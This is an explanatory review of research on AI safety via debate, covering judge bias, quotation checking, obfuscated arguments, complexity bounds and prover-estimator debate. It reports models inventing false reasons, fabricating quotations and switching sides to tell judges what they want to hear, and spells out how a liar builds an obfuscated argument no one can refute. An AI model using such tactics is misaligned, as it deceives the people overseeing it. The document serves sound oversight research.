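Much of this effect may come from invented reasons. When asked whether sharks can get cancer, the persuasive model answered absolutely not, because sharks have a unique immune system. That answer is confident, but it also gives a false reason that a judge might find plausible. The contest was also uneven because the instructions allowed only the lying model to persuade.

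### Whether sincerity shows

If judges could recognise sincerity, an honest debater's intuition might count for more than a bluff. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested whether debaters do better when they argue for what they believe. They asked four language models about moral dilemmas and other subjective questions, five times each and again in different words. They kept the 145 questions that every model answered consistently, treated those answers as beliefs, and had the models debate before a weaker judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

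All four models were more persuasive when they defended their own beliefs, which appears to favour the honest side. But when GPT-5-chat compared individual arguments without knowing which ones matched the writer's beliefs, it rated the insincere ones as clearer and more relevant. The insincere arguments also cited more evidence. Better arguments therefore probably do not explain why the models were more persuasive when they were sincere.

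Sincere debaters may have won because the judge already agreed with them. When different debaters argued the same question, the judge picked the same side about 78% to 86% of the time, depending on the format. Carro and colleagues infer that the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial role. Language models have similar training, so the judge may often have shared the debaters' opinions. The questions had no agreed right answers, so the experiment could not measure whether sincerity led to more accurate verdicts.

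Before some debates, the researchers let a model choose its side and told it that the judge was a person with opposing views. The models often abandoned their beliefs and took the judge's side, but they rarely switched when they had no description of the judge. A debater that picks its position this way is presenting what it thinks the judge wants to hear instead of its own intuition.

### Human judges

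People also respond to rhetoric that adds no evidence. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to judge AI debates about four detective stories. One side accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most debates, the researchers rewrote one side's speeches using one of four techniques: technical jargon, extra length, logical fallacies, or anchoring, which exploits people's tendency to stay close to the first thing they hear. They applied each technique equally often to the true and the false side, and registered their main hypothesis in advance.

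Together, the techniques moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Individual estimates ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant alone. Of the four techniques, jargon is most like an unsupported claim of expertise, because it makes a speech sound authoritative without adding a reason.

The average effect may be smaller in ordinary debates, because Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had moved at least one of six language-model judges in the intended direction and none in the opposite direction. They also told the debaters to use these techniques, so the experiment doesn't show that debaters would learn to use them in training.

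Recognising the manipulation seemed to help. The 30% of participants who correctly identified the manipulated side chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. Among participants who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. These are only correlations, but they fit the idea that judges do better when they focus on what they can check.

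Despite these weaknesses, debate can improve human judgement. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics. In the main debate experiment, accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. Accuracy did not improve with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge asks questions.

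The same debates helped language models less reliably. Accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% with GPT-5.2 as judge, but fell from 72.3% to 47.5% with the much smaller Gemma 3 4B. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) likewise found in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that debate improved on consultancy only when the judge was above a certain level of ability.

The human judges were right more often when they were confident. Across the debate and group-discussion experiments, 61.3% of judgements made after the debate were correct, compared with 74.0% of those where the judge stated a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. These judges had no reason to exaggerate their confidence. Neither experiment varied how confident the debaters claimed to be, so neither measures how much people trust a debater's confidence when it has no support.

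### Marking which quotations are real

Most earlier debate experiments gave debaters information that the judge lacked. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges who could not read a text were more accurate when two people who had read it debated than when they relied on consultancy. With more skilled debaters, judges' accuracy rose in debate and fell in consultancy. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to mathematics, coding and other tasks, with language models in every role. Debate again did better than consultancy when the researchers assigned the consultant a side at random.

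A judge who cannot read the text cannot directly check whether a debater has made up a quotation. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) therefore used a tool that compares each quotation with the text and marks it as verified or unverified. This turns one kind of unsupported claim, "the text says this", into a leaf that the judge can decide at a glance.

With the original instructions, the language model acting as judge treated unverified quotations as just as credible as verified ones, despite the marks. The researchers found that language models tend to accept whatever they are told unless they are carefully instructed. The researchers then explained the marks more explicitly and told the judge to consider them while reasoning.

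The researchers tested the new instructions by changing one side's quotations to unverified ones. The judge's accuracy was high when the dishonest debater's quotations were unverified and low when the honest debater's were. The judge now discounted unverified quotations, so making them up no longer helped a debater.

The same rule would probably have exposed many of the quotations that the critic invented in Kenton and colleagues' 2026 study, because a simple program can check quotations against the solver's text. But verifying a quotation shows only that the words are in the text. A debater can still quote a real sentence and assert, without argument, that it supports a false conclusion.

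*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) goes further and has the AI systems work together to reduce their disagreement to simpler points that the judge can verify. This improved judges' accuracy by 12.9% on average, and by up to 27.5% in some conditions. The method depends on reducing the disagreement to something the judge can check, which may never be possible for an intuition drawn from thousands of forgotten examples. A judge who has learned to discount unmarked claims will also discount that intuition, even when it is right.

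## What is lost if every claim must be argued?

The simplest defence against bluffing is a rule that the judge ignores any statement the debater can't support with reasons the judge can check. A liar then gains nothing by saying "I just know". The rule reduces completeness, because an honest debater whose answer rests on experience alone can no longer win. An honest debater can also lose when their answer has a full step-by-step argument, because they may need intuition to explain why the judge should distrust the liar's argument.

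### What experts know but cannot write down

Debate verifies knowledge that a system can set out in steps, but systems also learn by generalising from data. Barnes and Christiano illustrate the gap with human experts. An expert often has good grounds for being 90% confident in an answer, but they think the expert can much less often write down, in a reasonable time, an argument that the answer is 90% likely, with every step clear enough for a layperson to verify.

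They give reasons for this but no measurements. Experts have concepts that laypeople lack, and an argument that is short when stated with those concepts can become very long without them. Experts may also trust a concept because it has worked well for them, even if they could not derive it from anything simpler.

Irving thinks this is the normal way of knowing things. When 80,000 Hours asked him in August 2026 which fields of science most suit heuristics, he answered that by default all of them do. The reasons people or models then give may be only a "convincing rationalisation" of a guess. His example from outside science is ducking under a branch on a walk. He remembers seeing the branch and then ducking, but thinks reflexes made him duck and his brain made up the story afterwards. He concludes that safety methods have to work for systems that reason by heuristics, because no intelligent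 system will stop doing so.

The strict rule lets a debater guess first and find reasons later, as long as the reasons survive checking. It also lets the judge use intuition to decide at a leaf that a sentence is rude or a study is badly designed, without explaining why. The rule excludes only intuitions that the debater has and the judge lacks, but these are a large part of the reason for consulting a more capable system.

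Excluding unargued claims could also make oversight less safe. Barnes and Christiano want a method that lets people learn anything a model knows, including what it expects to happen if they follow its advice. Suppose a model predicts from experience that a plan will end badly, but can't show why. If every claim must be argued, a debater gains nothing by giving that warning. Barnes said on AXRP that access to everything a model knows would be enough to catch it deceiving people, but that it is less clear whether people need that much. Losing some of what a model knows may therefore be tolerable.

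### The physics debates

Barnes, Christiano and their colleagues at OpenAI ran into a larger drawback when they held debates between people. They took their questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that take careful understanding but little mathematics. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. (It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water.) People who knew physics argued for the right answer and for a wrong one. A judge who didn't know physics had at most ten minutes to read the debate and choose, and the team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time.

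The team kept changing the rules because dishonest debaters kept finding ways to win. In free-form debates, liars dodged questions or pretended not to understand them, and even able judges who spent about an hour on a debate were unreliable. The team therefore divided each debate into rounds that narrowed to one disputed claim. Liars then exploited ambiguous words. In one debate, "the iceberg" meant the ice alone at one point and the ice plus its air bubble at another. The team then let the opponent question a copy of the debater from earlier in the debate, whose answers could not depend on which meaning later became convenient.

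Another rule made debaters give up a little of their score each time they chose which claim to examine next. Barnes explained on AXRP that an honest debater can give up points a few times, reach the liar's mistake and win the points back, while a liar who attacks a sound argument keeps losing points because there is no mistake to find. But this works only if the honest debater knows where the mistake is. A liar could often make an argument whose mistake neither debater could locate, and the honest debater would then keep losing points without finding it. The team could not fix this problem.

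### How to build an argument that nobody can refute

An obfuscated argument has a conclusion that both debaters know is false. Only a few of its steps are wrong, but it has so many steps that the honest debater is unlikely to find a wrong one by searching. The dishonest debater doesn't know where the flaws are either, so its knowledge can't be used to find them.

Barnes and Christiano describe how to construct such arguments. The liar picks a subclaim that would probably be true if the liar's answer were right, but is about as likely to be true as false if the answer is wrong. The subclaim should sound like something an honest debater would say and be substantial enough to help the liar's case if the judge accepts it. The liar then argues that the subclaim is true and that it supports the answer, and defends both statements in the same way. Something is wrong at every level, but nobody can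 tell which part because each subclaim was about as likely to be true as false.

In the formal-logic version described earlier, the liar supports a false claim F with a toss-up statement, "A", and with "A implies F". The next level shows why the flaw is so hard to follow. To support "A", the liar chooses another toss-up, B, and claims that B implies A, and that if B implies A, then A is true. To support "A implies F", it does the same with a third toss-up, C. That makes four leaves. An "implies" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false, so exactly one of the four is false in every case:

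| The facts | The only false leaf |
|---|---|
| A is true, C is true | C implies (A implies F) |
| A is true, C is false | If C implies (A implies F), then A implies F |
| A is false, B is true | B implies A |
| A is false, B is false | If B implies A, then A is true |

If A, B and C are independent toss-ups for the honest debater, each leaf has a 25% chance of being the false one. The honest debater is certain that one of the four leaves is false, but has to admit that each is probably true. With ten levels, each leaf is 99.9% likely to be true, so a judge who checks one will almost certainly find nothing wrong with it.

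The same difficulty arises with RSA-2048, where each debater can say that one of the other's two claims must be wrong without knowing which. The liar claims that the number has no factors below some number *X* and none above it. The honest debater, who argues that it has prime factors, claims that a certain lemma is true and that, if it is, the test that detects factors never errs. If the judge keeps examining smaller steps, every step of the honest proof turns out to be true, but so does nearly every step of the liar's argument. The judge can reliably tell them apart only by checking a very large number of steps.

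Barnes and Christiano don't expect this particular trick to fool anyone, because the honest debater could probably convince the judge that checking a short proof is much easier than factoring RSA-2048. The liar's failure to find an error in the proof is then good evidence that it has none, but the honest debater's failure to find the factors is no evidence that they don't exist.

In physics, it is much harder to show which argument an opponent should be able to check. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a liar could build a convincing obfuscated argument for every physics question they studied, including ones about icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string.

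The evidence for this is limited. Barnes said on AXRP that the team had not robustly shown it by experiment. They wrote a number of these arguments, looked them over and concluded that a debater could get good at making them with practice, but they did not systematically test whether other experts could find the flaws. The evidence still carries some weight because, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out, the problem arose in ordinary debates about physics and not only in examples designed by theorists.

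Irving told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that researchers still had no good solution, and that the same problem could affect any method in which models help supervise other models. He also said that models' back-and-forth reasoning becomes less accurate after a few turns. If so, experiments on current models could miss a problem that appears when systems can sustain long arguments.

### Honest arguments look much the same

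A judge who rejected arguments that are long, or that depend on every one of many steps, would also reject honest arguments. Barnes and Christiano drew partial argument trees for the honest side of some of their physics questions. Two had around 30 claims each, with less than half of the tree filled in. Another, about three icebergs, had more than 20 claims, and only one of its branches had reached a leaf.

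The debaters also disagreed very little about individual leaves. In the trees with about 30 claims, the largest disagreement was between roughly 100% and 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a leaf to side with the honest debater. Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably unreasonable to expect.

Small doubts add up. If an argument depends on 30 independent steps, and each has a 4% chance of being wrong, there is a 71% chance that at least one is wrong. The liar can therefore attack a sound argument by expressing slight doubt about every step, without claiming that any particular step is false. Even a judge who is 99% sure of each step should be only 55% sure that an argument with 60 such steps contains no error.

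The judge also can't reject an argument because the debater reached its answer another way, since honest debaters too have to replace their shortcuts with longer arguments. In the iceberg tree, Barnes and Christiano noticed one claim on which the honest side would probably have lost, because they had not considered which Wikipedia quotations would be available to support it. The honest debater had the right answer and understood it, but would have had to go back and rebuild that part of the argument around all the forces on the iceberg so that a layperson could check it.

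### What the honest debater can sense but not show

An obfuscated argument succeeds only if the honest debater can't convince the judge that the argument is too tangled for anyone to check. Sometimes the honest debater doesn't know that it is too tangled. But Barnes and Christiano also describe cases in which the honest debater knows this and can't convey why in a debate, because its reason is an intuition from many examples.

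A reader of their post suggested that if an argument looks obfuscated, the honest debater should start a new debate about whether it is. Barnes agreed that this was the natural next step, but worried that the debater's reasons would be hard to defend. They might amount to "I've done a bunch of physics problems" and a feeling that one approach will get messy while another is cleaner. An expert might well be right to distrust an argument on those grounds. But a liar can say the same about a sound argument, and a judge who hasn't done the physics problems can't tell whose feeling is genuine.

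A judge's sense of what looks suspicious helps only in fields the judge knows. Barnes said on AXRP that an obfuscated argument about mechanics might strike her as fishy, because energy arguments are usually simpler than arguments about forces. In quantum physics, she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like. This is a serious limitation because debate is meant for questions that the judge doesn't understand.

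Requiring an argument for every claim can hurt the honest debater even when it has a complete argument for its answer. If the liar also has an argument, and the honest debater has only a hunch that it is flawed, the judge sees two long arguments and no demonstrated flaw in either. Accepting the hunch would help the honest debater here, but the same policy would let liars defeat sound arguments in other debates by claiming hunches of their own.

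Training might reduce this loss. Barnes suggested that people may forget the reasons for their beliefs because remembering them has rarely been useful. Debate rewards models for explaining themselves convincingly, so it might teach them to reason in ways they can later explain. This could help when a model skips steps in its reasoning, but not when it relies on a heuristic and hasn't kept the examples that support it.

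### From PSPACE to MA

Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve or check them, gives a more precise account of what debate loses. Four classes matter here, and each contains all the problems in the classes above it:

| Class | Problems it contains |
|---|---|
| NP | A "yes" answer has a short proof that an efficient checker can verify |
| MA | The same, except that the checker can make random choices and may occasionally be wrong |
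| PSPACE | A computer with a reasonable amount of memory can solve them, however long it takes |
| NEXP | A "yes" answer has a proof, but the proof and the time to check it may be exponentially long |

In this table, "short", "efficient" and "reasonable" mean that the requirement grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

Irving and colleagues showed that an efficient judge can decide problems in PSPACE if the debate is played perfectly, but only problems in NP by checking a proof. Barnes and Christiano extended this to NEXP with a rule that lets debaters question earlier copies of each other. The judge could then in principle reach the right answer even if the full argument was exponentially long, provided a person could understand each step.

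Both results assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power, which nobody expected of real systems. Researchers hoped that a model's learned concepts would let it find the few parts of an enormous argument that mattered, without working through all of it, and show them to the judge. Obfuscated arguments undermine this hope, because a liar can choose an argument that the honest debater's concepts do not apply to. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if debaters can do only an efficient amount of computation, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA.

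MA is close to what the judge could already check without debate. Like NP, it requires a short proof, but it also allows the checker to use randomness. In this idealised setting, debate between limited debaters no longer lets the judge reach conclusions whose full arguments are too long to write down.

Debate can still save the judge a great deal of time. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts how many bits of a debate a judge must read to decide it correctly. If a circuit of *s* logic gates can compute the answer, the judge needs at most log₂ *s* + 3 bits, which is about 23 for a million gates and 33 for a billion. For essentially everything debate can decide in principle, the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. The main obstacle is therefore the work the debaters must do to find the right bits to show.

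### Writing out the whole argument

If debaters can't reliably find flaws in arguments that exist only in outline, one solution is to make them write everything down. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proves how well this can work. In the simplest version, Alice writes out every step leading to her answer. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Alice wins if the step is right, and otherwise Bob wins.

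An obfuscated argument doesn't work here because every step is small enough for a person to judge. An honest Bob can go through the steps one at a time until he finds a bad one. If the work takes *T* steps, the honest debater needs computation proportional to *T* log *T*, only slightly more than the work itself. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with *T*. Lying is therefore harder than refuting a lie in this setting, and the honest side wins even if the liar has unlimited computing power.

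Brown-Cohen and colleagues also cover human judgements that vary from person to person. In their example, Alice reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and has to leave out studies with clearly flawed methods. She excludes one study and estimates a 75% chance that a person would call it clearly flawed. If Bob disputes this, the judge puts the question to human raters, and Alice wins if close to 75% of them call the study clearly flawed. Leaving an estimate like this unargued does no harm, because it is about the judge's own opinion and the raters can test it directly.

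This version works well only if small errors in the estimates have a small effect on the final conclusion. In the proof, *K* is the most that such errors can be magnified, and the number of human judgements grows with the square of *K*. That number is constant only in the sense that it doesn't increase with the length of the work. With the figures in the published protocol, settling one disputed estimate would take roughly 20 million samples even if *K* were 1, so the result is a better guide to how the effort grows than to how much effort a real debate would take.

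Writing the argument is the larger burden. In the earlier example of a debate about a change to a program, the author would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this "a significant sacrifice" in their later work on prover-estimator debate, in which one debater assigns probabilities to the other's claims. The 2023 protocol also requires an argument that a person with enough time could verify in full by reading it, which excludes any answer that a model reached by intuition and can't support with such an argument.

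### When the written argument is too long

Turning an intuition into an argument may be possible in principle but take far too long in practice. An intuition is a computation inside a model, and computer scientists widely assume that any realistic computer can imitate any other with only a polynomial slowdown. If human judgement is a computation too, people should be able to follow a translation of whatever the model did. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 follow-up to the doubly-efficient protocol, accepts this reasoning but points out that a polynomial slowdown can still make the translation impossibly long. If the slowdown were the hundredth power, ten steps for the model would become 10¹⁰⁰ steps for a person. The post suggests that the human version of a learned heuristic might be as long as the model's entire training data.

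Debaters could avoid writing out the full argument by expanding only the disputed steps. Suppose Alice's reasoning takes 1,000 steps in her own terms, and each expands into 1,000 steps that a person can judge. The full argument would have a million steps. If Bob disputes one of Alice's steps and she expands only that one, she writes 2,000 steps in total.

But this again works only if Bob knows which step to pick. Alice can write 1,000 steps whose truth neither of them knows, and answer them all as if she knew. If one answer is wrong, Bob may have to expand every step to find it, which brings the total back to a million. Alice is largely bluffing, though, and if Bob could expose the bluff, he wouldn't need to find the wrong step.

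The post describes a way Bob might do this. In the RSA example, he could multiply two large primes of his own and ask a fresh copy of Alice, which has not seen the debate, whether the result has a prime factor in a certain range. Bob knows the answer because he chose the primes. If the copy claims to know the answer, Bob can continue the debate on his own problem, and he wins if the copy's answer is false. If the copy admits that it doesn't know, Bob has to pick one of Alice's original steps.

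This requires Bob to make problems that he can answer and that Alice can't distinguish from the real ones. He can't do this for some kinds of problem, such as some that involve reversing a cryptographic hash function, a scrambling procedure designed to be hard to reverse. If the task is always to find an input that gives one fixed output, producing even one problem with its solution is hard. If the required output can vary, Bob can choose an input, scramble it and ask Alice for an input that gives the result.

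One reader objected that the fresh copy could say "I don't know" without lying, so it is also unclear what Bob's test would prove. According to the reply, Bob would need to show that his problem was about as difficult as the original, but nobody knew how to state this similarity in a useful form. Stating it would probably be even harder for an intuition about physics or people than for factoring.

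### Fragile and robust arguments

Bob can sometimes expose a false argument without knowing where the flaws are, if a false conclusion would require many of them. Li and colleagues give the example of a claim that is true if most of the published papers on a subject are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 of them meet both conditions. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so she is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and have at least a one in four chance of finding an error.

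If Alice says that only 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, a single mistake could reverse the conclusion, and Bob's chance of finding it with one random pick falls to 1 in 50. Li and colleagues let Bob object that such an argument is too sensitive to small errors. Alice loses if he is right, so she can win only with arguments that would survive a few mistakes.

The difference grows as debaters break the papers' claims into further claims. With three levels like the robust example, Bob has at least a 1 in 64 chance of reaching a false leaf in one debate. About 300 repetitions would give him a 99% chance of finding one, even though the full tree could have 970,299 leaves. With three levels like the fragile example, his chance in one debate could be as low as 1 in 125,000. In the formal-logic tree, both halves of every split have to be true, so a liar needs only one false leaf among the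 1,024, and picking leaves at random is no better than searching them all.

This protocol is complete only for claims that have a robust argument. A true claim loses if its only available argument is fragile. Li and colleagues consider this a natural restriction, because people should be suspicious of an argument that relies on many imprecise judgements and fails if any one of them is wrong. Such fragility is a good reason not to rely on the argument, but the conclusion may still be true, and an expert may have good reasons to believe it that never come up in the debate.

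Li and colleagues also prove that their protocol is close to the best possible. If even the most robust argument for a claim gives Bob a 1 in *r* chance of picking a flaw at each of *d* levels, any protocol needs on the order of *r* to the power *d* questions to find a flawed subclaim reliably. The proof assumes that a protocol uses human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers, with no access to how people reach them. A protocol that handles more fragile arguments would have to drop this assumption, which all previous theoretical work on debate shares.

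Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments small or robust enough to verify in these ways. They see two ways to supervise systems that make such decisions. Researchers could find a restricted class of arguments in which debaters reliably notice flaws. Otherwise, people would need a reason to trust what a model has learned from its data without making it argue each case, which is the aim of a proposal called imitative generalisation.

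## Can one debater be allowed to give estimates without reasons?

An honest debater that faces an obfuscated argument knows that the argument contains a flaw but can't find it. In most debate protocols, the debater has to pick one step to attack, so this knowledge is almost useless. Prover-estimator debate lets it spread its doubt over all the steps by giving each one a probability, without ever having to explain those probabilities.

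Brown-Cohen and colleagues revised their account of this protocol in July 2026. One debater, the prover, answers the question and splits its answer into subclaims. The other, the estimator, only says how likely each subclaim is to be true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's figure is too high or too low. Apart from a small starting reward, the prover earns points only if it is right about this. If neither debater can find the flaw in a false argument, the prover can't tell which figures are wrong, so on average its guesses earn it nothing.

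*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) gives the example of someone reviewing a program that puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. The function is probably full of bugs, but the reviewer can't easily say where, and the program's author may not know either. The reviewer can still reasonably doubt that any given part works.

### How a debate runs

1. The prover answers a question yes or no, and the estimator states the probability that the answer is yes. The more the estimator agrees with the prover, the larger the prover's starting reward.
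2. The prover says whether the estimator's figure for the current claim is too low, too high or about right. It then splits the claim into subclaims whose answers settle it.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims and for every combination of them, such as the first being true and the second false.
4. These probabilities imply a new figure for the current claim. If the new figure differs from the old one in the direction the prover named, the prover gains the difference. If it differs in the other direction, the prover loses the difference. "About right" earns nothing.
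5. The prover picks one subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat with that subclaim as the current claim.
6. When the current claim is small enough, the judge decides it, and the verdict replaces the new figure in step 4.

The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. The prover has to supply its evidence for the last claim without seeing the rest of the debate, so it can't adapt the evidence to the path the debate has taken.

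An estimator that wrongly rejects a true answer can stay consistent for a while by rejecting subclaims too. Eventually it either gives an accurate estimate, which contradicts its earlier one, or reaches a claim that the judge decides. Because each round is worth more than the one before, an honest prover then gains more than it lost earlier.

### One final round in numbers

Suppose the prover has split its answer into ten subclaims, all of which must be true for the answer to be correct, and the judge can decide whether any one of them is true. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. The prover picks one and says that 90% is too low. The prover gains 0.1 (1 minus 0.9) if the judge finds the subclaim true, and loses 0.9 if the judge finds it false.

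If all ten subclaims are true, the prover gains 0.1 whichever one it picks. If one is false and nobody knows which, the prover has a 90% chance of picking a true one, so its average gain is

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

Saying "too high" doesn't help, because the prover then loses 0.1 nine times out of ten and gains 0.9 the other time. The same calculation for other estimates shows why the estimator has no reason to exaggerate its doubts or hide them:

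| Estimate for each subclaim | All true, prover says "too low" | One false, prover says "too low" | One false, prover says "too high" |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | +0.5 | +0.4 | −0.4 |
| 90% | +0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 100% | 0 | −0.1 | +0.1 |

When there is one hidden flaw, 90% is the only estimate that leaves the prover nothing to gain. When there is no flaw, the more doubt the estimator expresses, the more points it loses. In an ordinary debate, a debater could say "I just know this is wrong" about a sound argument without penalty. Here the prover can respond to that bluff by narrowing the dispute to a claim that the judge can check.

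These are averages, so a single debate can be misleading. With one hidden flaw and estimates of 90%, a dishonest prover that always says "too low" gains 0.1 in nine debates out of ten, just as an honest prover would. The difference appears over many debates. After 50, the chance that the prover has never picked the false subclaim is only about 0.5%. The method therefore suits training, which uses many debates, better than checking one important answer.

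The calculation also assumes that the prover doesn't know which subclaim is false. If it knows and the estimator doesn't, it can pick one of the other nine, say that 90% is too low, and gain 0.1 every time. When a reader of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post asked about this case, Irving replied that the protocol is meant for debaters with the same heuristics, such as two copies of one model. If the prover is a stronger or very different model, it may be able to steer the argument in ways the estimator can't defend against.

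### Linked errors and a corrected theorem

In the example with one hidden flaw, the estimator should give the prover's answer a 0% chance of being true, even though it gives each subclaim a 90% chance. These estimates are consistent because exactly one of the ten subclaims is false, so the errors are not independent. If they were, all ten subclaims would be true about 35% of the time. The estimator therefore has to give probabilities for combinations of subclaims as well as for individual ones.

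An earlier preprint had an error in its main theorem because of how it defined stability, the requirement that small errors about the subclaims change the conclusion only a little. The original definition measured those errors with conditional probabilities (how likely a subclaim is given the answers to others), while the corrected one uses marginal probabilities (how likely each subclaim is on its own).

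The two can be very different when errors are linked. In the example, each subclaim taken alone has a 10% chance of being false, but if the first nine are true, the tenth is certain to be false. An estimator can therefore reject a whole answer while expressing only a little doubt about each part. The corrected definition accounts for this. Three of the paper's six authors, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, found and fixed the error. Brown-Cohen and Irving's 2025 post describes the older version, and some of its rules differ from the steps above.

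Suppose that each subclaim, taken alone, has at most an ε probability of being answered wrongly. Under the corrected definition, the argument is ρ-stable if these errors have at most a ρ × ε probability of changing the conclusion, however the errors are linked. The number ρ measures how much the argument can magnify small errors, so a lower ρ means a more stable argument.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with the claim that most studies of a drug find it effective, when two thirds of them do. If there are 12 studies, eight support the claim, and overturning two of those eight leaves a tie, which makes the claim false. If an estimator expects two of the eight to be wrong but doesn't know which, each has a 25% chance of being wrong, while the conclusion is certain to fail. The error grows from 25% to 100%, so ρ is 4.

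A chain of ten claims that must all be true has a ρ of 10 by the same definition, and a chain of 30 has a ρ of 30. With ten claims, the estimator can say that exactly one is false while giving each only a 10% chance of being false. Proofs and long calculations are often chains like this.

The difference grows with each level of splitting. Suppose the estimator rejects a true answer outright and spreads its doubt as thinly as the argument allows. This is how much doubt it needs about each disputed subclaim:

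| Number of times the argument splits | Majority of studies (ρ = 4) | Chain of ten (ρ = 10) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 25% | 10% |
| 2 | 6.25% | 1% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 0.1% |

The last-round reward depends on how wrong the estimator is about the claim the judge decides. An honest prover with a three-level argument can therefore gain about 0.016 in that round if its argument is like the drug studies, but may gain only 0.001 if it is a series of chains.

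### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem compares what an honest prover can earn with what a dishonest one can. If the argument splits *d* times and every split is ρ-stable, an honest prover can guarantee itself

average payoff ≥ 1/ρᵈ⁺¹

This is the completeness half of the theorem, and it holds even against an estimator with unlimited computing power. It also requires that the prover can answer every subclaim in its argument correctly. If each of these two conditions holds on all but a fraction γ of questions, the guarantee holds on all but a fraction 2γ.

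For soundness, the theorem says that for any prover there is an estimator that can hold it to

average payoff ≤ (share of questions the prover answers correctly)/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η

Here η is a margin that the estimator can reduce by using more computation. This half of the theorem doesn't require the prover's arguments to be stable, so the bound holds even if a dishonest prover chooses subclaims that nobody can answer.

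If ρ is 4 and there are three levels, an honest prover that always has a suitable argument earns at least 1/256, or about 0.0039. A prover that is always wrong earns at most η, and one that is right 90% of the time earns at most about 0.0035 plus η. These differences are small, so η must be small too, but they let trainers use the prover's average payoff to judge whether training has worked, without knowing the right answers.

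Brown-Cohen and colleagues also consider where training should end up, assuming that the prover settles on a strategy first and the estimator then adapts to it. If both are close to their best strategies, and suitable arguments exist for nearly all the questions, the prover answers a fraction of more than 1 − 5ε of them correctly, where ε is a tolerance that the trainers choose. With ε at 1%, more than 95% of the answers are correct. To approximate this order of play, they recommend updating the estimator several times for each update to the prover.

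### Estimates that look like the truth

An estimator can achieve this without knowing which subclaims are true. Its probabilities only have to be good enough that the prover can't tell them apart from the truth. For example, RSA-2048 either has a factor below some number *X* or it doesn't, but if neither debater can factor such numbers, a well-chosen probability may be as good as the answer for this purpose. Across many such numbers, the prover can't predict when the estimate is too high or too low.

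The proof makes this precise by defining when estimates are indistinguishable from the truth. Suppose the prover runs a test many times on answers drawn from the estimator's probabilities, and many times on the true answers. The estimates are indistinguishable from the truth if the two average results differ by less than a small amount δ for every test the prover could perform with a limited amount of computation. Trying to name the direction of an error is one such test, so the prover's average reward from any round is less than 2δ.

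To show that such estimates exist, the proof starts with an estimator that treats every combination of answers as equally likely. If some test can tell its estimates from the truth, the proof adjusts them in the direction the test indicates and looks for another test. Each test uses only what the prover can compute, so the estimator in effect makes the prover play against itself. This kind of step-by-step adjustment is called online gradient descent, and a standard result shows that it must stop after a limited number of steps.

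Nobody can run this procedure, because each adjustment requires the true answers. The proof shows only that a suitable estimator of limited size exists, and training has to find it some other way.

Its size is at most on the order of

*q* × 2³*q* × *n* × *d*² / η²

where 2³*q* means 2 to the power 3*q*, *q* is the number of subclaims in each split, and *n* is the length of the question. The size measures the number of basic operations, each of which may consult the prover. The power of 2 appears because the estimator has to consider every combination of answers. With three subclaims per split it is 512, but with the 12 drug studies it is about 69 billion. The theorem therefore treats *q* as a small constant, and a debate about a large literature would have to divide it into small groups. This is an upper limit from a proof, so a trained estimator might need much less.

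Stable arguments also need fewer debates. If an opponent picks subclaims at random in a three-level argument with 12 subclaims per split, finding a single hidden flaw takes on the order of 1,728 debates. In prover-estimator debate with a ρ of 4, getting a useful training signal takes on the order of 64. But if all 12 subclaims must be true, ρ is also 12 and this advantage disappears.

### Unargued doubt and unargued support

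These rules suggest which intuitions a debate can safely accept, although Brown-Cohen and colleagues don't put it this way. The estimator can express doubt without giving reasons because the protocol tests the doubt. The prover can't ask to be trusted without giving reasons, because it has to be ready to answer subclaims down to ones the judge can decide.

Someone who has solved hundreds of physics problems may feel that an argument is too messy to trust. As an estimator, that person could lower the probabilities, and the judge would not have to decide whether the feeling was sincere or how much experience lay behind it. If the argument was sound and stable, the prover could lead the debate to a claim where the estimator would lose points for the low estimate. A hunch that something is wrong somewhere would therefore be useful in a way that it isn't in ordinary debate.

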